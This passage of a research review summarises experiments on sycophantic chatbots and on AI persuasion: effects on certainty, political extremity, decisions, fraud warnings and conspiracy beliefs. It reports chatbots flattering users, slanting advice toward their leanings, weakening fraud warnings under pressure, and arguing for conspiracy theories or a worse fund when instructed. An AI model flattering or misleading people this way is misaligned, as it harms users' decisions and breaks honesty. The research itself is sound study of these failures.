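Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot. They generated its replies with GPT-4o, then ran them through the model again to remove any validating language. In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The people with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Each topic left room for bad advice because the user was considering something that might be unwise,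 such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, they were not significantly more certain and did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person. In a separate 1,099-person experiment about conflicts, people who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one.

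These results are consistent with much of the gap in Cheng's experiments coming from the critical chatbot. They don't prove it, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked different questions, and blaming the other person more is not the same as feeling more in the right. The lack of a difference between the neutral and sycophantic chatbots could also mean that both left users surer than they would have been alone, since Cheng and colleagues found that people hear neutral replies as approval. The main results can't rule this out because they compare the chatbots with one another and not with the group that had none.

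Agreement may also change what people do without making them more certain. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice.

### Political attitudes and self-regard

An experiment on politics came closer to a no-advice control. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to a chatbot told to validate their view, some to one that questioned it, and some to the default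 chatbot. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme (further from the neutral midpoint) and more certain. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports increases of 2.68 percentage points in extremity and 4.04 in certainty. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. The changes are small, but they followed one brief conversation on subjects that many participants had probably thought about for years.

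Assuming both changes in extremity are relative to the control group, the two chatbots differed by about five points, and the disagreeable chatbot caused nearly half of that gap. Without a control group, only the total gap would have been visible. Cheng's one-point gap may be split in a similar way.

The default chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would. This is an important limit on the case for amplification, because most people use chatbots without asking them to be agreeable. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to be more even-handed about gun control than about a user's quarrels. If so, its default behaviour would amplify only some beliefs.

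Support for gun control is an attitude, not a prediction, so it can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. But an agreeable chatbot that makes both supporters and opponents more extreme still moves them further apart, even if neither side has learned anything false.

The agreeable chatbots also raised people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of all the results, this comes closest to measuring a belief that people want to hold, since nearly everyone would like to be cleverer and kinder than average. A chatbot's approval of their views on immigration is poor evidence that they are. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference on a similar measure after three weeks. The boost may be short-lived, or a neutral chatbot that takes people's problems seriously may also provide some of it.

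In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the effect of flattery from that of evidence. The experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some agreeable chatbots gave facts supporting the user's view, while others validated the user without giving any facts. The disagreeable chatbots were divided in the same way. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to a disagreeable one, but there was no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

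For political attitudes, one-sided evidence seems to matter more than praise, which supports the worry behind the mathematical models. But the comparison is again between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots. The disagreeable ones presumably gave facts that supported the other side, so some of the difference may have come from people moderating their views after hearing good counterarguments.

Cheng's participants responded strongly to replies that contained little outside evidence. They may have treated the chatbot's verdict itself as evidence of who was right in a quarrel. A man who isn't sure whether he was rude learns something if an impartial listener tells him he wasn't. If he thinks the chatbot is impartial, he will give its approval too much weight, even if he doesn't care about being praised.

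### Users convinced of great discoveries

In the most extreme reports of amplification, people came to believe, over long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a great discovery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) found that the chatbots in such conversations attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot compared a user's idea to the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These users had been told something that many people would love to believe, unlike the accountant who thought he was trapped in a false universe.

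The cases show that a chatbot can keep encouraging a delusion, but not how often this happens. The 37.5% is a share of messages in conversations that researchers chose because something had gone wrong, not a share of users. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many people had similar conversations, including those who lost interest or got a sensible answer and never appeared in a news story. We would also need to know how many of the affected users would have become deluded without a chatbot, since people were convincing themselves of false discoveries long before chatbots.

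## The case for correction: choices that moved away from the first leaning

Most of the experiments on quarrels and politics compared one chatbot with another. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared consulting a chatbot with consulting nobody for 30 decisions. The chatbot took the user's side, which fits the case for amplification, but people with opposite leanings made more similar choices with it than without it.

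### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults online in March 2026 and gave each person ten tasks picked at random from a set of 30. The tasks came from an earlier project by other economists, which made it hard to choose ones that would favour a particular result. Some tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer, while others, such as deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, depended on taste or conscience. Decisions in 24 of the tasks could affect real payments, usually of a few dollars, and the other six tasks were hypothetical.

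Participants read a task, answered two comprehension questions, and clicked one of two buttons to say which way they were leaning. In the no-advice control, they then went straight to the decision. In the other two conditions, they first talked to a chatbot. The default chatbot was told only to have a short, friendly conversation, while the other was also told to help the user "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

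Each conversation began with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but only about 14% did. They then had to chat for two and a half to four minutes.

One of the tasks is the dictator game, a standard experiment on generosity. The participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles on the way, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people in the control group who lean toward sending a substantial amount send $2.00 on average, and those who lean toward sending little send $1.00, a gap of $1.00. If the averages are $1.90 and $1.10 among people who talk to the chatbot first, the chatbot has narrowed the gap by 20 cents, to $0.80.

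Cents can't be averaged with tax bills or hours of work, so Conlon and Schwardmann divided each result by the standard deviation of the control group's choices, a measure of how widely those choices vary. If the standard deviation here is $1.00, the chatbot caused convergence of 0.20 standard deviations. If the averages had instead moved to $2.10 and $0.90, it would have caused divergence of the same size.

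### A chatbot on the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann drew up a list of 201 considerations, each a reason to go one way or the other on a task. In a task about how many counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, for example, the decent hourly rate is a reason to do more and the boredom is a reason to do fewer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read all 10,019 conversations and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. (Research assistants checked 160 of the conversations. The model agreed with them 79% of the time, and they agreed with one another 73% of the time.)

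Of the considerations the default chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also report the slant as 28.7 percentage points, which is the sum of two gaps, one for reasons to choose a higher answer and one for reasons to choose a lower answer. Their estimates imply that a typical consideration had about a 40% chance of coming up if it supported the user's leaning and about 26% if it didn't. The slant was already present in the chatbot's replies to the ready-made opening messages, so users did not create it by arguing their side. In all 30 tasks, the default chatbot also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

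This is a clear slant, but it didn't exclude reasons on the other side. One participant was leaning toward taking on many counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would mean more money, but warned that the work could get tedious. It calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes of counting. It praised the participant's idea of treating the tables as haystacks with needles in them. When it learned that the participant couldn't back out, it recommended a number they were sure to finish. The participant committed to 10 jobs of a possible 20. We can't know what the same person would have chosen alone, but the chatbot was both encouraging and informative in the same conversation.

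### Effects on choices and accuracy

After talking to the default chatbot, people who had leaned toward a higher answer chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people in the control group. Those who had leaned toward a lower answer chose 0.10 higher. Together these shifts narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without advice.

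The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. In ten of them the convergence was at least marginally significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10% of the time. Only one task, a question about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed divergence by the same standard. Chance alone should produce about three such results, counting both directions, so the one divergent result could easily be chance, but ten convergent results are hard to explain that way.

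The headline figure probably overstates the effect because three of the tasks allowed only two answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Someone already leaning toward cooperating can't respond to encouragement by cooperating more, but can respond to a counterargument by switching. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead used people's stated certainty about which option was better for those three tasks, the average convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations. This estimate is fairer because people could move either way, and it is still too large to put down to chance.

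The two groups' answers could converge without improving, because a confusing advisor would also bring them together by making everyone's answers more random. The best check on this comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer. In one of them, a Red Bag holds 60% red marbles and a Blue Bag holds 40%. The Blue Bag was twice as likely to be chosen, and a marble drawn from the chosen bag was red. The chosen bag is still more likely to be the Blue Bag. The odds on the Red Bag started at 1 to 2, and a red marble multiplies them by 1.5, which makes them 3 to 4, or about 43%. A chatbot that mentions that the Blue Bag was more likely to be chosen can correct someone who leaned toward the Red Bag after thinking only about the marble's colour.

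Across these seven tasks, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default chatbot than without advice. The gain is modest, but it would be surprising if the chatbot had merely confused people. The other 23 tasks, such as deciding how much to send a stranger, can't be checked this way because they have no correct answer.

### Adding sycophancy

The extra instruction raised the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77%, mainly by making the chatbot leave out opposing ones. The chance that it mentioned a typical opposing consideration fell from about 26% to 15%, while the chance for a supporting one rose only from about 40% to 45%.

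The table compares each chatbot with no advice. The figures are in standard deviations. They adjust for differences between people and between tasks, so the first is slightly smaller than the 0.22 above.

| Change compared with no advice | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.21 | −0.04 (may be chance) |
| Gap in confidence about which side is right | −0.05 (may be chance) | +0.12 |
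| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (may be chance) |
| Certainty about one's own choice, same tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about one's own choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

Extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence, but it did not push people's choices further apart than they would have been with no advice.

The results for confidence are less reassuring, because feeling surer is poor evidence of having learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the default chatbot informative. But the more sycophantic chatbot made people at least as certain, and clearly more certain on tasks without a correct answer, even though it probably taught them less. Its effect on accuracy is uncertain, since without the adjustments its users' errors fell by 0.10, almost as much as with the default chatbot.

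Participants also rated how likely it was that the best answer lay on one side of a dividing line, such as above or below $1.50 in the dictator game. The more sycophantic chatbot moved these ratings further apart. Its users made roughly the choices they would have made anyway, but became surer that their side was right. The experiment that offers the best evidence for correction therefore also has evidence that a chatbot can amplify a belief, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found when people discussed politics with agreeable chatbots.

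With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still produced some convergence but GPT-5.2 produced none, even though GPT-5.2 had done at least as well by default. A newer model may be both a better advisor and better at following an instruction to reassure people.

Comparing two levels of sycophancy can't show how much sycophancy it would take to make choices diverge. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running a multi-stage experiment on how people respond to different levels, focusing on economically important decisions.

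### What researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. They described the experiment and all 30 tasks in the survey. About 85% of the researchers correctly expected a chatbot like ChatGPT to be sycophantic. When asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic, 82.3% predicted divergence. Only 10% predicted convergence of at least 0.13 standard deviations, the amount the experiment found on the measure described to them. Senior researchers did about as badly as junior ones, and computer scientists did about as badly as economists.

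Most of the researchers surveyed had read the descriptions and expected sycophancy to do harm, which helps answer the objection that nobody would have expected harm in tasks this dry. But their mistake doesn't make the experiment more accurate or show that the tasks resemble the situations in which people are most easily misled. Some respondents may have been thinking of the alarming cases in the news.

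Only six of the 249 predicted the pattern that appeared, in which advice brings people together but extra sycophancy weakens the effect. Most of the few who expected convergence thought users would notice the flattery and begin to doubt themselves. If they had been right, the more sycophantic chatbot would have produced more convergence than the default one.

### Why the advice brought people together

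Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot worked mainly by giving people information. Their evidence is the gain in accuracy and differences between conversations with the default chatbot. Convergence was stronger when a smaller share of the considerations supported the user. Their estimate implies that an evenly balanced conversation would bring people about 0.15 standard deviations closer together than one in which the usual 62% of considerations supported the user. Each additional checkable fact from the chatbot was associated with about 0.09 more convergence. In tasks with a correct answer, convergence was much stronger when the chatbot had mentioned a number close to that answer.

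The share of supporting considerations also predicted the outcome better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues' results on politics similarly suggested that one-sided evidence matters more than praise.

These patterns are correlations, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not randomly assign which conversations would contain more facts. Someone who asks the chatbot many factual questions may already be less attached to her leaning. The analysis adjusts for each person's general tendencies, but not for the possibility that the same person is curious about one task and stubborn about the next.

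A simpler explanation is that the chat gave people a few more minutes to think. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this because neither longer chats nor chats with more questions from the chatbot produced more convergence. The evidence on length is weak, since every chat lasted roughly three minutes. The second chatbot is better evidence, because its users chatted for just as long and showed almost no convergence, so the content of the conversation must matter. But extra thinking time could still have helped both groups, with heavy sycophancy cancelling the benefit for the second chatbot's users. A control group that spent three minutes thinking alone would settle this.

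Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether praise makes criticism easier to accept. They found no evidence that it does, since opposing considerations had no more effect in conversations that also contained plenty of support. Contrast with the more sycophantic chatbot was also not the only reason the default one seemed critical. If it had been, convergence would have grown as participants met both chatbots, but there was no clear trend across the ten tasks.

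The data also do not support the idea that opposing considerations carry more weight because people haven't already thought of them. One more supporting consideration pushed people apart at least as much as one more opposing one brought them together.

The default chatbot offered more support than opposition, so people's choices should have diverged if they added up what they heard. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect a chatbot to take their side and discount the usual amount of support.

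### How far the result reaches

The tasks suited the chatbot, which can correct people only if it raises something relevant that they have overlooked. Several are textbook problems that economists have written about for decades, so a language model's training data probably covered the main considerations on both sides. The opening message also described each problem in the researchers' neutral words. By contrast, a man asking about a fight with his brother supplies all the facts himself, and may leave out the ones that make him look bad. A founder asking whether her firm will survive may get back little beyond what she told the chatbot.

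Participants also had little reason to defend their leanings, which they had formed only a minute or two earlier, about small sums of money or imaginary horses. The leanings strongly predicted what people in the control group chose, so they were not arbitrary. But changing one's mind about how much water a fictional farmer should save for the autumn hurts one's pride very little. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves a person's identity, and cite the experiments on politics and personal conflicts.

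Eight of the tasks involved moral questions, such as whether to hide bad news from a customer. These tasks most resemble the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. Convergence was 0.07 standard deviations in these tasks and 0.16 in the rest. Both the 0.07 and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether moral questions are an exception.

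Each subject had one conversation of a few minutes, which is long enough for a chatbot to mention a fact the subject had overlooked but probably too short for the hundred-round spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

Most importantly, a leaning differs from a wish. Someone who leans toward a larger tax bill in the tax task is guessing at arithmetic and has no reason to hope the imaginary taxpayer owes more. In other tasks the leaning is closer to a desire, as when a person would rather have her $2 now than wait a week for 2% interest, but she is choosing what she wants, not predicting whether it will happen. The experiment shows that a sycophantic advisor can move people away from a first inclination, but not what happens to a belief that someone would hate to give up.

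### A forecast of the stock market

One task asked for a forecast about something people often have hopes for. Participants imagined putting $100 into the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and predicted what it would be worth after three years. Before predicting, they said whether they leaned toward larger gains or toward losses and small gains. Considerations included the market's long record of growth and the promise of new technology on the optimistic side, and past crashes and the chance that a bubble would burst on the other.

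The forecasts did not diverge significantly after people talked to the default chatbot. This is weak evidence against an effect, because only about 170 people did each task in each condition, too few to detect a moderate one.

The stock forecast was one of five financial tasks. Across the five, people who had leaned toward the higher answer lowered their answers by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, while those who had leaned toward the lower answer barely changed theirs. If the stock forecasts followed this pattern, the chatbot made optimists less optimistic and had little effect on pessimists. But in another of the five tasks the higher answer meant a bigger tax bill, so the average across the tasks is weak evidence about optimism.

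Nobody can yet say whether the chatbot improved these forecasts, since the three-year forecast period ends in March 2029. The task also offered no bonus for accuracy, one of the few things that has sometimes reduced bias in economic forecasts.

Even a precise result would not measure wishful thinking, because everyone imagined owning the same investment and so had the same imaginary reason to want the market to rise. Measuring a preference gap also requires people who want it to fall. The participants who leaned toward larger gains may have been hopeful, or may have known that the index had usually gone up. An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying some people if the market rises and others if it falls, much as Windschitl and colleagues gave students a reason to want one toy car to win.

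## The case for correction: warning and persuading people who are already convinced

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had held their leanings for only a minute or two. Someone who has spent a month reading about an investment, or ten years believing that NASA faked the moon landing, has much more to give up. A chatbot can correct such a person only if it contradicts them and they take the contradiction seriously. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

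### Warnings for investors who are keen on a fraud

Investment fraud is a good test of whether a chatbot will contradict someone, because victims usually want the scheme to be real and its soundness is a matter of fact. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) described twelve investments to seven models in 3,360 conversations. Three were sound, such as an S&P 500 index fund, and three were risky but legitimate. The other six were frauds or close to it, such as a cryptocurrency robot that supposedly earned 15% a month with no losing months.

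Half the conversations opened with a request for an honest assessment. In the other half, the user called the opportunity "really exciting" and said they were "already fairly keen". Powdthavee predicted before collecting the data that enthusiasm would weaken the warnings, but it didn't. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 (no warning) to 5 (an unambiguous warning of fraud). Answers about the six worst investments averaged 4.64 with a keen user and 4.57 with a neutral one. No model recommended any of the six in its first answer.

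GPT-4o was one of the seven models, and in personal conflicts it tended to take the user's side. Powdthavee suggests that when the signs of fraud are clear, developers' training against harmful answers may override the habit of agreeing. The questions may also have helped, since both versions ended by asking whether the investment was legitimate, what the red flags were and whether to go ahead. Someone who badly wants to invest may not ask about red flags.

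The user then wrote twice more. By the second message every user was keen, whatever the first message had said, and might claim to have done more research or mention a friend who had made money from something similar. GPT-4o mini's average warning score fell from about 4.4 to about 2, below the 3 that Powdthavee set as the minimum for a clear warning. Llama's fell by 0.8 points and GPT-4o's by 0.5, while Claude's and Gemini's rose slightly. One conversation concerned a fund that had supposedly paid 12% a year for nine years, including during the 2008 crash. When the user claimed to have done more research, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and gave a checklist for going ahead.

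Some of the decline may have happened because models had just listed the red flags and had less reason to repeat them when the user merely said he was excited, but there was no neutral second message for comparison. Models strengthened their warnings when the user's third message was a request for a specific reason not to go ahead, and weakened them further when he asked what it would take for them to support his decision. They switched to recommending one of the six in only 9 of 3,350 follow-up answers.

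Warnings were also weaker when the fraud was less obvious. Most models gave near-maximum warnings about impossible returns and textbook scams, but milder ones about two schemes that were merely implausible, such as a currency account averaging 18% a year with one small loss in six years. Gemini's warnings dropped most, and averaged only 1.9 for the risky but legitimate investments, compared with 3.6 for Claude's. Under pressure, models stopped warning altogether in 6% to 8% of conversations about the two implausible schemes and in no more than 1.4% of those about the more obvious frauds, though the average fall in warning strength was not reliably larger for the implausible schemes. Real frauds are rarely as obvious as the ones in this experiment, and the football fans' wishful thinking was strongest when the evidence was evenly balanced.

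Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults, most of them financially literate, to act as the advisor. They recommended the worst investments to 13% of neutral investors and 14% of keen ones, so the investor's enthusiasm hardly swayed people either. Under pressure, 16% to 26% of those who had warned the investor said they were no longer doing so, depending on the type of fraud and the opening message. For the models, the figure was never above 8%.

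The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Their 0% is partly because they recommended fewer investments of any kind. They endorsed the sound ones only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. The 0% also depends on which model judged the answers. When Claude rescored 250 of the models' answers, a sample weighted toward borderline cases, it counted 20% as endorsements, while GPT-4o had counted 3%. The two judges agreed every time on whether an answer contained a warning, so the result for warnings is more reliable than the 0%.

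A company that deploys a chatbot can also weaken the chatbot's warnings. Powdthavee instructed four of the models to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm. Every first answer about the frauds still contained a warning, but the warnings' average strength fell by 0.24 points for neutral users and 0.44 points for keen ones.

Because the investors were scripted, these results measure the advice but not its effect on people. A real investor might read a stern warning and still send the money.

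### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that people who are already convinced will listen to a chatbot concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was given their evidence and instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

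The conversations lasted about eight minutes. Belief fell by about a fifth of its original strength, or 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Participants in the first experiment gave similar ratings ten days and two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the study's data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months.

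This is a large effect for beliefs thought to resist evidence, but most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by only about 6 points more than in the control group.

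Many psychologists explain conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a sense of control or of being special. The experiments count against a strong version of that view, in which people believe because they want to and facts have almost no effect. They are weaker evidence about wishful thinking, because wanting to hold a belief differs from wanting it to be true. A woman who thinks the government is hiding a vaccine's dangers may enjoy knowing what others don't, but she presumably doesn't hope the vaccine is dangerous. The study's closest measure of desire was a question about how important the theory was to the participant.

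### Why the conversations work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time. In the first of their two new studies, all 1,290 participants talked to a GPT-4 chatbot about their own theory.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the chatbot argues from evidence | 10.9 |
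| The chatbot has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. Its chatbot told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but changed people's views only about a third as much. Each comparison could reliably detect a drop only if it was more than half the standard effect, so smaller differences between the other versions may exist. The result is still consistent with Rathje and colleagues' findings on political attitudes.

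The second study, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. After adjusting for the control group and differences in starting beliefs, the single message had about 79% of the standard conversation's effect.

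Trust in AI helps a little but does not explain the result, and the evidence seems to matter more than who presents it. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, even people with low trust in AI moved about 11 points more than the control group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think the chatbot is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that it works for health conspiracies even though people know they are talking to an AI.

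If so, the method should work less well when there is little evidence to present. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the chatbot still reduced belief in conspiracies about these events, but only by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on facts and more on the argument that it was too early to draw conclusions.

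A third group read a fixed list of the known facts. The conversations reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump study and 6.5 points more in the Kirk study, so giving everyone the same facts achieved little. Similarly, accurate polls had no visible effect on wishful thinking in the earlier election study. A general fact sheet may not address any of a believer's particular reasons for a belief.

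The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump study, a gunman hid on Trump's property. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the chatbot were less likely than the others to think the truth about the second would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk study found no effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, though general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

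### Correcting a misconception, or only discussing it

All of these chatbots had instructions to argue against the participant's theory or supply facts against it. People who discuss a cherished idea with an ordinary chatbot have given it no such instruction. The clearest test of how much this difference matters comes from personal finance.

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people rate their agreement with ten statements on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants didn't know that all ten were common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market. Each participant then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. In the first of three experiments, they discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose instructions included counterarguments from finance professors. They also discussed a neutral statement with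 no correct answer. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral statement, and the drop was still there ten days later among those who returned. On average, people ended up near zero, unsure about the misconception rather than opposed to it.

The analysis of the second experiment included 721 people in four groups. One group talked to a chatbot told to correct the misconception, and another got a response from a chatbot told only to engage with it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for believing it, and the fourth defined financial terms. The correcting chatbot reduced agreement by 49 points more than defining financial terms did. That is about a quarter of the 200-point scale, a larger share than the conspiracy conversations produced. The chatbot that only engaged with the misconception had no measurable effect on average.

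Although the average barely moved, a worrying share of people who used the merely engaging chatbot became more convinced of the misconception. Ross and colleagues counted a person as entrenched if they moved at least five points further toward it. This happened to 10.8% of people who did the vocabulary task and 27.6% of those who got the chatbot. Writing down one's own reasons increased entrenchment by only about 9 percentage points, so the chatbot had an additional effect. Other people in the chatbot's group must have become more doubtful, offsetting the change in the average.

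The comparison between the two chatbots is imperfect. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns. The researchers also excluded people who hadn't sent it enough relevant messages, and in all they excluded 24% of its group and 1% of the other's. The people who remained in the correcting chatbot's group may have been unusually willing to engage, which could inflate the 49 points. But this doesn't explain why the other chatbot left more people entrenched than the vocabulary task did.

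Sycophancy is one explanation. According to Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, So told a conference that off-the-shelf chatbots have less impact partly because they reinforce what users believe. But the paper contains evidence for another cause. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with the same ten misconceptions, its answers varied, and on average it agreed with several of them. A model can therefore mislead users without flattering them, by endorsing a misconception even when nobody is hoping for that answer.

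In the two finance studies, GPT-4o warned keen investors about obvious frauds without being told to, but did not correct ordinary misconceptions unless told to. The difference may be that it contradicts people only when it reliably recognises the error. If so, a user's enthusiasm would do the most damage on questions where the model's own answer is unstable. Neither study tested this directly.

A correction also has to suit the person receiving it. In the third experiment, arguments pitched well below a participant's financial knowledge corrected the misconception by about 29 points less than arguments at the right level. People found the simpler arguments less convincing and the chatbot less competent.

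### Persuasion toward the wrong answer

A chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief may be equally able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the chatbot to make things up, except where noted in the table.

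| Chatbot | Change in belief, instructed to argue for the theory | Change in belief, instructed to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

For both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the average effects in the two directions were about equal, even though a fact-check rated roughly nine in ten of the theories false. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting chatbot was developing an idea that already appealed to them.

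Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds and barely changed the effect of debunking. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Promotion still raised belief overall, and it also did so in the conversations with the most accurate claims, as Chandra and colleagues' simulation of a factual chatbot would predict.

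GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that won't readily argue for a falsehood, though the other three models complied in at least 88% of conversations.

Truth had two other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false.

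These participants began undecided, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100 in the first experiment. The results show that chatbots can create conviction, but not how much they could strengthen the belief of someone already convinced. A believer at 95 has little room to move up the scale, although a chatbot's agreement might still make her more willing to act on the belief or harder to correct later.

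*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a similar result for the choice of an investment fund, with real money at stake. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and took 3%. If the index stays flat, an investment of 50 units leaves 0.91 × 48, or 43.7, in the first fund and 0.97 × 44, or 42.7, in the second. Changes in the index multiply both amounts equally, so the first fund pays more whatever the market does. The second fund is better for anyone investing 67 units or more.

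Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised this to 87% when told to promote the better fund and lowered it to 34% when told to promote the worse one. In a separate test with no fund to promote, the model picked the better one 99% of the time, so its bad advice didn't come from misreading the fees. Human advisors who earned a commission also swayed people in both directions, but by less.

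The participants had only just seen the two funds and presumably all wanted the higher payout, so the chatbot was steering people who didn't already favour either fund. A customer who already liked the worse fund might be easier to steer toward it and harder to steer away from it.

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be warier of an advisor with something to gain. In another version of the experiment, they presented the chatbot as the bank's and told investors that the bank's representative, another participant, might earn a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose, without saying which fund earned it. The warning made no measurable difference. 90% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 35% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

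## Forecasting with an AI assistant

An AI assistant might make people's forecasts more accurate, and it might also remove the error caused by wishful thinking. The football fans showed that accuracy can improve while this bias stays the same, so the two effects need to be tested separately.

### A careful assistant and an overconfident one

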